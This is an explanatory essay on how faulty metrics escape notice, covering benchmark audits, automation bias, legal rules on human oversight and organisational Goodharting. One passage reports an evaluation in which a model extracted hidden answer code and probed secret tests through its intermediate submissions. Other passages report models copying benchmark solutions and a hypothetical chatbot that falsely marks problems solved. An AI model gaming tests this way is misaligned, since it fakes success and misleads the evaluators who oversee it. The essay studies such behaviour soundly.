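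The 5% and the 42% aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch added problems after the launch and may have counted different kinds of error. But if the original problems contained errors about as often as the later ones, the second reviewers spotted about one faulty problem in eight.

People made the final judgments in all three audits, which supports the idea that people can recognise a bad metric. But the audits also show that experts can examine a bad metric and still approve it. The faults in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath took about a year and a half to expose, and AI helped to find them. OpenAI says such flaws are now easier to detect because models can inspect tests, prompts and failed attempts in far more depth than was practical before.

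The engineers were still useful, because they named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. Such tests let incomplete code pass, which makes an AI look better than it is.

### Errors in both directions

Benchmark errors can understate an AI's ability, though critics usually worry about the opposite. Tests that reject correct answers lower a model's score, and they were the most common fault in the SWE-bench Verified audit. Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath raised models' scores and left their rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. The errors would therefore have made little difference to someone choosing between two models, but someone using the old version to decide whether AI could do a mathematician's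 work would have underestimated the AI.

Other faults raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't make clear. The model's written reasoning showed that it had information from the software's release notes, where the parameter appears. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI audited it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had found some models copying answers from the projects' records of past changes.

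The two kinds of error can partly cancel out. Suppose an AI does 80 of 100 tasks correctly. Overly strict tests reject 15 of those 80, and lenient tests accept 5 of the 20 it got wrong, so it scores 70. An auditor who examines only the tasks marked as failed will repair the strict tests and raise the score to 85, which is 5 too high. AI developers have an obvious reason to examine the tasks their models are marked as failing, but an organisation that wants the true figure also needs someone to examine the tasks marked as passed.

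### When a model exploits the test

Sometimes evaluators can see that a metric has failed but can't agree on a corrected number. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests were checking.

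| How METR counts an attempt that involves cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

To tell which row is right, an evaluator has to decide what the test was for, because running the same tasks again wouldn't settle it. A company that wants to know whether a model can write good software should treat a stolen answer as a failure, but one worried about break-ins might count the theft as evidence of skill.

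METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It instead judged the model's abilities from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. This fallback is reasonable but weak, because the other benchmarks may have their own faults. METR noticed the problem with its metric during the evaluation, much sooner than the benchmark auditors did, because it checked for cheating as well as recording whether the tests passed.

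### Call workers and a faulty risk score

These auditors were looking for faults, and staff with a normal caseload may be less alert to them. Researchers had a rare chance to study this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, the workers also saw a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the children's risk. Some scores were wrong because a technical fault sometimes made database queries return zeros when a family had a record.

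De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They had good reason to be concerned, as social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others.

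Workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. If the tool rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all cases flagged this way, and still investigated 57% of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention research on Maryland judges, who tended to discount mistakenly harsh sentencing recommendations but were more likely to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. People may therefore correct errors in one direction more readily than in the other.

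The call workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They could hear the caller and open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined later would do as well. Their study looked back at real decisions and didn't vary any of these conditions, so it can't show which ones mattered.

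The workers corrected many individual cases but apparently didn't detect the fault behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed the figures that went into each score. A worker who saw a score that didn't fit a family had no way to tell a broken database query from the tool's ordinary errors, but someone who compared many such cases could have told them apart. A supervisor who pulled the files of low-scoring families that workers chose to investigate anyway would probably have found histories that the tool was counting as zero.

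### How readily people accept wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, are less encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

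Training people to use AI doesn't solve the problem. In 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions on six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct suggestions.

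The trial had no group without AI, so part of the 14 points may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Other studies fill that gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below its baseline. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which wrong computer prompts made people miss cancers they had identified on their own. It also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice reduced accuracy under either label, so some apparent deference to machines may be deference to any adviser.

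The amount of harm depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Researchers who want to study errors have to plant many of them. The AI was wrong 30% of the time in the main part of the mammogram study, and half the time for the doctors in the Pakistani trial who received any errors. In a randomised trial of lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) used an AI's real predictions, which were wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120, a pathologist did worse by adopting the wrong prediction. Improvements were more frequent than losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

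Explanations are an unreliable remedy. Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that showing clinicians a visual explanation didn't remove the harm done by biased AI recommendations. Warnings seem to work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

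In all of these experiments, the researchers already knew the right answers. The doctors had to catch wrong outputs, and none had to question the standard the researchers used to grade them. The traffic light wouldn't reveal a mistaken standard if all three models had learned it. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about whether staff notice a bad metric, but they make it harder to believe that people will notice one merely because they approve each decision.

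### Rules that put a person on every decision

Many governments nonetheless rely on people to protect the public from faulty algorithms. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents that call for human oversight, including laws, draft laws and official guidance. Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. He argues that the policies therefore make it seem safe to adopt flawed algorithms without fixing them.

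The call workers in Allegheny County are a partial exception. They corrected many scores that were too low, though they also investigated most of the cases that the tool had wrongly flagged. Removing the workers would still have lost most of the corrections.

Green uses "oversight" to mean a human judgment on each individual decision, such as a judge choosing whether to follow a risk score. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the case before the agency could use the algorithm. He doesn't want governments to drop oversight and leave the decisions to algorithms. His process would make somebody responsible for asking what the algorithm predicts and whether that is what the agency should care about. A clerk with 40 files to approve in a morning has little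 chance to ask this.

### How many cases someone has to check

Staff can also look for a faulty metric after it is in use, by reviewing a sample of cases. Suppose the metric misleads in 1% of cases, and a skilled reviewer who examines one of these recognises the problem 60% of the time. Each randomly chosen case then has a 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.6%, chance of exposing the fault. The chance that at least one of n cases exposes it is

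1 − (1 − 0.006)ⁿ

For 200 cases this comes to about 70%. The table shows how the result changes with the share of misleading cases and the reviewer's skill.

| Cases in which the metric misleads | Chance that the reviewer recognises one | Chance of at least one detection in 200 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 99.8% | About 100 |
| 1% | 60% | 70% | About 500 |
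| 1% | 12% | 21% | About 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 11% | About 5,000 |

If the insurer decides 10,000 claims a year and a review takes ten minutes, reviewing 200 claims takes 33 hours and reviewing all of them takes 1,667. Checking every claim would turn up about 60 examples of the fault, but the insurer may need only one or two to start an investigation. This weakens the argument for having a person review every claim to notice a bad metric, though she may still be worth keeping for the individual errors she corrects.

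A reviewer's skill matters as much as the number of cases she reviews. The third row uses 12%, which may have been the detection rate of FrontierMath's second reviews. At that rate, a reviewer needs five times as many cases. She also has to avoid false alarms, because if she wrongly objects to 5% of the sound cases, a sample of 200 will produce about ten mistaken objections and one correct one. Somebody has to examine all eleven, preferably against evidence from outside the metric.

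Choosing cases deliberately can reduce the number of reviews needed. If the insurer can use AI or a record of staff overrides to find a group of cases in which the metric is wrong 10% of the time, 50 reviews are enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one error. OpenAI did something similar when it used o3's failures to select problems. But searching among failures mostly finds tests that are too strict, so the insurer should also draw some of its sample at random from all its decisions, including those that scored well.

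The arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent, so it would be misleading if the insurer took all 200 from one office or one week and the fault occurred elsewhere. It also assumes that the reviewer's successes are independent. Suppose the 60% means that six reviewers in ten always recognise this fault and the other four never do. A single reviewer chosen at random then has only a 52% chance of finding it in 200 cases, and reviewing more cases cannot raise that above 60%. Adding a second reviewer with a different background would help more than doubling the sample.

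It also assumes that somebody acts on the reviewer's report. If that happens only half the time, a 70% chance of detecting the fault becomes a 35% chance of repairing it. An organisation that has cut the staff who knew these cases may have nobody to make the report. Outside evaluators can also face obstacles to reporting what they find. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

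## Whether accountability needs a human decision-maker

Finding a faulty rule achieves little if nobody has to do anything about it. Many people want humans to make important decisions so that somebody has to answer for the result, which has little to do with how accurate or observant the humans are.

Answering for a decision can mean giving reasons for it, letting people challenge it, bearing the consequences if it was wrong, and having the authority to correct it. If an insurer's software refuses a traveller's claim, some of these may be possible even though no person made the decision.

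The reasons the traveller needs are the rule the software applied and the facts it used. A clerk who had no part in the decision can give him these if the system keeps a usable record. An examiner could explain her own refusal more fully, but she may not know what influenced her. For example, a Louisiana judge who gave a longer sentence because of a football result would not have told the defendant so.

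Whoever hears a challenge needs time and independence, and a second person is usually better placed to hear it than the one who made the decision. But an organisation that relies on appeals will miss the errors that nobody appeals. In the invented insurance test, the AI wrongly refused 20 claims and the examiner 10. If half of the claimants wrongly refused by the AI appeal and a human corrects nine in ten of those refusals, 11 wrong refusals remain, about as many as the examiner made before any appeals, but if only one in five appeals, about 16 remain.

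Software can't lose its job or its reputation, but the insurer can pay compensation, a regulator can fine it, and the insurer's directors can dismiss the manager who chose the software. Somebody has to bear the consequences of a bad decision, but it needn't be whoever made it. Without a human decision-maker, the insurer might lose the extra care that people take when they expect to be blamed.

Finally, someone must be able to reverse the refusal, and someone must be able to change the rule behind it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes the economist Dan Davies's "fundamental law", which holds that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. Under this law, accountability for the refusal can rest with an appeals officer who has the power to pay the claim, but not with an examiner who must follow the software.

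Accountability after the event is therefore often possible without a human decision-maker, but it works badly when a decision does harm that can't be undone. If software wrongly keeps a defendant in jail over a weekend, a successful appeal on Monday doesn't give him back the two days, or his job if he lost it for missing a shift. Someone has to be able to step in before such a decision takes effect. In sentencing, where remorse matters, many people would also say a defendant is owed a hearing before someone he could persuade.

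### Policies that nobody present can change

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies (2024) argues more broadly against decisions that no individual seems to have made. He uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which nobody can be held to answer. Today in the Markets' *Why accountability is an increasingly elusive endeavour* retells his example of an overbooked flight, from which the airline removes the passengers with the fewest frequent-flyer miles. The employee at the gate didn't set this policy and can't change it, and the chief executive can say that she too was only following company policy.

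This is a good argument for giving a person discretion. If the employee could make an exception for a passenger on his way to a funeral, he would have someone to persuade, and she would have to answer for her choice. Software that applied the policy at the gate would remove that possibility. The airline could also blame the supplier, and the supplier could blame the settings the airline chose.

However, everyone in Davies's example is human. He argues that a company or government department can make decisions completely different from what the people in it intend. A Working Library applies this to the American broadcaster Fox, where nobody seems to have explicitly decided to lie about voting machines. Staff knew they had to keep audience numbers up, and the lying followed from that. Keeping people in their jobs would not have solved this problem, because people already held those jobs and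 were serving the metric.

An organisation that wants to avoid an accountability sink therefore has to give somebody real authority, which has its own drawbacks. An employee who can make exceptions for funerals can also make them for her friends, and two employees may treat the same passenger differently.

### Blame without control

An organisation can also keep a person in the process without giving her much power. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system may take the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

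One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but operators thought the reactor was getting too much water and shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Yet a front-page headline two weeks later read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

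Elish finds a similar pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, had to take over. They misread the situation, and the plane hit the sea less than five minutes later. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts on other planes. American rules make the pilot directly responsible for an aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

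The closest case to an employee who approves an AI's decisions is the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and it disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while it was running. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

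Elish doesn't deny that the people in these cases made mistakes. Nor are people blamed for every accident. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the story came out, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of work. Elish studies a few well-known accidents, focusing on how the public saw them, so the examples show that misplaced blame can happen but not how often it does.

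They are still a warning to any organisation that keeps a person mainly so that someone is responsible. Suppose an examiner has to approve 200 of the software's refusals in an eight-hour day, and a proper look at a file takes ten minutes. She can examine 48. Her name is on all 200, but by Davies's law she can't be accountable for the other 152. If one of those becomes a scandal, the insurer can blame her for a decision that its own schedule gave her no time to check.

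### Sharing the blame with a recommendation

Sometimes a person can instead shift blame to the software. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there could already hear whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began to recommend "lenient bail", meaning release without posting money, for everyone rated low or moderate. The algorithm still calculated risk the same way.

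If a recommendation only tells judges how risky someone is, this one should have had no effect, because they could already get that information. Albright's alternative explanation is that it changed what a mistake would cost the judge. In the model, she demands money bail when

P(detained) × cost of detaining < P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct

where the costs are the criticism she expects. Suppose a defendant has a 50% chance of staying in jail if she demands money, at a cost of 3 to her, and a 20% chance of misconduct if she doesn't, at a cost of 10. Demanding money costs her 1.5 on average and leniency costs 2, so she demands money. If she can say that she was following the official recommendation, misconduct might cost her only 6. Leniency then costs 1.2, and she releases the same defendant with the same risk.

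Before the law, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail. The law raised this share by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, for whom it made no recommendation. To separate the recommendation from other influences, Albright looked at defendants just below the cut-off for high risk. They were already somewhat more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, and the recommendation widened the gap by 6.2 points. Some judges may not have asked for the risk rating until the law required it, so Albright puts the effect of the recommendation at 4.6 to 6.2 points. Among defendants just above the cut-off, 16% got lenient bail, so this is an increase of 30–40%.

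Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed an algorithm to see that these people were low-risk, so new information can't easily explain the change.

Albright didn't observe judges' fear of blame directly and describes the results only as consistent with it. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted. Avoiding effort is a less likely explanation, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the telephone. Stated reasons this brief may also explain little about how a human decision-maker reached a decision.

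If fear of blame does matter, it could discourage the very overrides that make a person worth keeping. Albright cites a school therapist who found it hard to imagine sending someone home after an algorithm had rated that person high-risk. Suppose an examiner gets 10 units of blame for a wrong override but only 4 for going along with a wrong recommendation. If she thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability p, she avoids more blame by overriding it only when

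10 × (1 − p) < 4 × p

which means that p has to be above 10/14, or about 71%. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the insurer would want her to override whenever p is above 50%. It loses her judgment in every case between the two figures. It could fix this by treating both kinds of mistake alike when it reviews her work.

### Judges who face voters

One might expect stronger accountability to make people decide more carefully. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* by studying bail judges, some of whom were about to face competitive elections. The study covered 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019, and 17 of the 55 judges were up for reelection in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, but judges released 67% of those defendants anyway.

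Judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the election, then went back to their usual practice shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little.

This is evidence against a simple link between accountability and good decisions. The judges responded to public scrutiny by relying more on the algorithm, which other research suggests is more accurate than most judges' overrides. Yet the additional detentions made the public little or no safer. If the judges had discovered a better way to decide, they would also have had a reason to keep using it after the election.

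Selective labels help explain why voters might reward this behaviour. Suppose a judge detains ten more people, three of whom would have committed an offence if released. Had she released them, voters might have heard about those three offences and blamed her. Nobody can identify the seven who would have behaved well, because they were detained too. She can therefore lower her risk of criticism by detaining people needlessly, and voters who want good decisions cannot see that she is doing it.

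The result concerns one kind of accountability, in which the public judges officials mainly by visible failures. An appeal court that examined a judge's reasons might affect her differently, since it could criticise a needless detention as well as a risky release. The study also can't rule out a small improvement in safety. But an organisation can't assume a person will decide better just because she has more to lose.

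### Inspecting software

Some economists argue that algorithms could be more accountable than people, at least for discrimination. A regulator who suspects a recruiter of prejudice can't rerun the recruiter's decision with one fact changed. The recruiter may say she prefers graduates of a certain university because they do better work, and the regulator may be unable to tell whether that is her real reason.

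*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) includes this difficulty in a mathematical model of hiring. The regulator doesn't know which firms discriminate or which facts about applicants predict good work. If it lets firms consider more facts, honest firms choose better employees, but prejudiced firms can use some of those facts to keep a disadvantaged group out. If it bans those facts, honest firms make worse choices and some discrimination still remains.

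The regulator can do better if firms use algorithms and disclose the training data, the training procedure and the rule that turns predictions into decisions. It can then check whether an applicant's university predicts good work, and require firms with similar jobs to hire by the same rule. In the model, this eliminates discrimination. It also leads to the surprising recommendation that regulators should let a fully disclosed algorithm use any fact that helps it predict, including an applicant's group.

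Without disclosure, the advantage largely disappears, and the regulator can do no better than apply rules much like those for human recruiters. The result also assumes, among other simplifications, that applicants with the same recorded characteristics are equally productive on average, whatever their group. And disclosure doesn't determine what an algorithm should aim for. An auditor with full access to the health-care algorithm could have seen that it predicted cost, but somebody still had to recognise that cost was the wrong goal.

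Software is therefore easier to examine than a person only if someone outside the organisation has access to it. Individual applicants rarely have the access or skill to examine it, which leaves a role for regulators, researchers and courts. Large language models are harder to examine because even full access doesn't reveal a simple rule. Testers can still change one detail of a case and run it many times, which they can't do with a recruiter.

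### What the law requires

Current law mostly requires some human involvement but seldom requires a person to make the first decision. The GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, comes closest to doing so. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

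Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding the systems' limits, staying alert to automation bias, and being able to override or stop them. These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

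California passed a narrower law on 30 September 2026, effective 1 July 2027. People could support it even if they thought software was at least as efficient as managers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) accepted that automated systems can far exceed people in efficiency and scale, but warned that relying on them for life-changing decisions can be hazardous without proper oversight.

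The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the system's output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate or can't confirm it. The employer must also give the employee a written notice and the contact details of someone who can provide more information. Each violation carries a $500 penalty. An earlier version would have let workers sue for damages, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), but the final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. A broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions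 For the Workplace* (2026).

The law provides some parts of accountability better than others. The human reviewer may confirm the output using the same data that produced it. If a faulty scanner makes a warehouse worker look slow, a manager who checks only the scanner's records will agree with the software. The worker can ask for a description of his own data, which could help him find that mistake, but he has no right to see the training data or the decision rule, which the regulator in Rambachan and colleagues' model would need to detect discrimination. The law also does not require that the person he contacts be able to reverse the dismissal.

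California also protects some professional roles more directly. One new law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, as PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports. Another bars lawyers from handing core legal work entirely to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*.

For most other jobs, California's new rules let an employer replace staff with AI as long as it tells them. National Law Review reports that from January 2027, employers must state in the notice already required before mass layoffs when automation is the main cause, and list the jobs and tasks affected. They don't have to say who will be accountable to their customers after the layoffs.

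## How removing people for efficiency can turn a metric into the goal

California's new layoff notices can't list work that nobody recorded as a task, such as calming a frightened claimant or warning a colleague that a rule is producing odd results. The employer pays for the hours this takes, so the work appears in the accounts only as a cost.

Removing people for efficiency can start organisation-level Goodharting, in which an organisation changes its staff or process to improve a metric and harms the goal that the metric stood for. People who do a lot of unrecorded work look slow or expensive, so managers remove them. The metric improves because the cost is gone and the metric never included what their work achieved. The people most likely to report the loss are also gone, so managers hear no bad news, conclude that the cut succeeded, and use it to justify the next one.

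### A dashboard that ranks teams backwards

Suppose a team costs 10 units and works ten hours. It spends seven hours on scored work worth 1 unit an hour and three on unscored work worth 2 units an hour. An AI costs 8 units and does ten hours of scored work.

| | Team | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scored value | 7 | 10 |
| Unscored value | 6 | 0 |
| Cost | 10 | 8 |
| Net value on the dashboard | −3 | 2 |
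| True net value | 3 | 2 |

The manager's dashboard shows a gain of 5 units from replacing the team, but the organisation loses 1. Replacement saves 2 units in costs. If a cheaper AI raised that saving above 3, removing the team would be right even with the unscored work counted in full.

The dashboard is also a poor guide to where to cut next. Suppose other teams cost the same and differ only in how many of their ten hours go to unscored work. A team with u unscored hours has a true net value of (10 − u) + 2u − 10, which is u. The dashboard leaves out the 2u, so it shows −u.

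| Unscored hours in the team | Gain from the AI on the dashboard | True gain from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | 7 | −3 |

A manager who cuts the worst-looking team first therefore cuts the most valuable one. This holds only if an unscored hour is worth more than a scored one. If unscored hours are worth only half a unit each, because staff spend them in pointless meetings, the dashboard ranks the teams correctly.

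In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, an employee divides her attention between tasks, and her employer can measure only some of them. If the employer pays her more for the measured tasks, she neglects the others, so a fixed wage can be better for the employer. Holmström and Milgrom also show why it can help to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another.

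In the example, the organisation could give the AI the ten scored hours for 8 units and pay a person 3 units for the three unscored hours. True net value would be 10 + 6 − 11, or 5 units, more than with either the team or the AI alone. But the dashboard would show −1, compared with 2 for the AI alone, so the next efficiency review would recommend cutting the person. The two kinds of work may also be hard to separate, because an examiner who no longer handles claims may stop noticing what is wrong with them.

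### Pushing an incomplete score further

A score that leaves something out can still be useful for a while. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that improves the world according to an incomplete list of what a person wants. In one example, a system recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its score includes only the first two. All four compete for limited space and attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of their squares at 100.

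The numbers below fit that limit. The system starts out doing little for revenue and engagement, and none of the four values is allowed to fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Score fully optimised | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the true total rises at first and then falls below where it started. Someone who checked after the early improvements would have found the true total rising with the score. The same could happen to an organisation whose first round of cuts removed real waste, so that success would be poor evidence that a fourth round would help.

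Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system optimising a score that omits some of a person's goals settles on a final state, the omitted goals end up at their lowest possible level. They also give conditions under which continued optimisation will eventually leave the person worse off than any given level. Broadly, the goals must compete for limited resources, each must bring diminishing returns as it increases, and at least one omitted goal must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. Laws, professional habits or customers' complaints may prevent such a fall in a workplace.

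One remedy in the model is to hold everything outside the score constant while the robot improves the rest. This works in theory but is hard in practice, because the robot would have to protect things that nobody has listed. Another remedy is for a person to keep revising the score, each time choosing the goals that matter most in the current situation. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't stop the person from changing the score. An organisation that removes the people who understand the unscored work loses its best source of revisions.

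*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss in terms of control, defined as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. Control requires a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. Sensing can fail because an indicator is distorted, too coarse or too late. Managers can lose control in this sense when their dashboard omits what their staff used to tell them, even if every system does exactly what they ordered.

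### Four ways for a measure to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise these variants. The examples in the table apply them to staffing.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure and the goal are imperfectly related, so choosing by the measure partly selects for the difference between them | A firm closes the office with the lowest score, which had an unlucky year |
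| Extremal | The relation holds in the usual range and breaks down outside it | Cutting a review from 30 minutes to 20 does no harm, but cutting it to 2 does |
| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but changing one doesn't change the other | Short calls go with happy customers because easy problems are quick to solve, so hurrying the calls doesn't help |
| Adversarial | Somebody games the measure | A supplier's chatbot marks a problem as solved when the customer gives up |

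The regressional variant seems the easiest to correct, according to *Embedded Agency*. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone can expect them to be worse than their height suggests, and adjust for that. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour looks normal until it changes sharply.

The use of AI in the worked example is closest to the causal variant. When people did the work, the same staff did both the scored and unscored parts, so the two came together. When software produces the scored output, the unscored work no longer comes with it.

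The harm from optimising a measure depends partly on how large the gap between the measure and the goal can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how common very large gaps are. Long tails make harm more likely. An organisation should therefore worry more about a score that misses a rare disaster than about one that misses many small courtesies, even if the average omission is the same size.

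### Managers who take the measure for the strategy

Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for treating a measure as if it were the strategy it stands for. A bank might want lasting customer relationships and measure them by the number of accounts each customer holds. Over time, its managers may come to see opening more accounts as the strategy. The usual example is Wells Fargo, where staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't authorised.

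In surrogation, the manager sincerely believes that she is serving the goal, unlike in deliberate gaming. In experiments published in 2012, Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler found that people playing managers were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy than when it depended on several. In a later experiment, the same researchers found that people who had helped choose the strategy were less prone to it. These were short exercises with invented companies, so they show that the effect exists but not how strongly it influences decisions about staff.

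*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically that even slight confusion between means and ends can cause serious trouble in AI systems. In its main example, an agent can stay at an intermediate step or go on to the goal. The intermediate step is useful only because it leads to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it gets another chance.

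Suppose an agent earns a reward of 20 for reaching a goal, which takes 100 days, for an average of 0.2 a day. If the designer mistakenly gives the agent a reward of 1 for each day it spends at an intermediate step, it earns five times as much by staying there. A mistaken reward only a twentieth the size of the real one is enough to make the agent permanently stop pursuing the goal.

Lower costs are a means too, since an organisation wants to use the money it saves. Cost reports arrive every month, while a reputation for fair treatment takes years to build. A manager whose bonus includes a modest monthly reward for savings may be in much the same position as the agent.

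### Goodharting or an ordinary mistake

A failed replacement isn't always an example of Goodhart's law, since an employer may simply have overestimated the product. Managers are likely to correct that kind of mistake because it usually shows up in the figures they already watch. They are less likely to correct Goodharting because it makes those figures look better.

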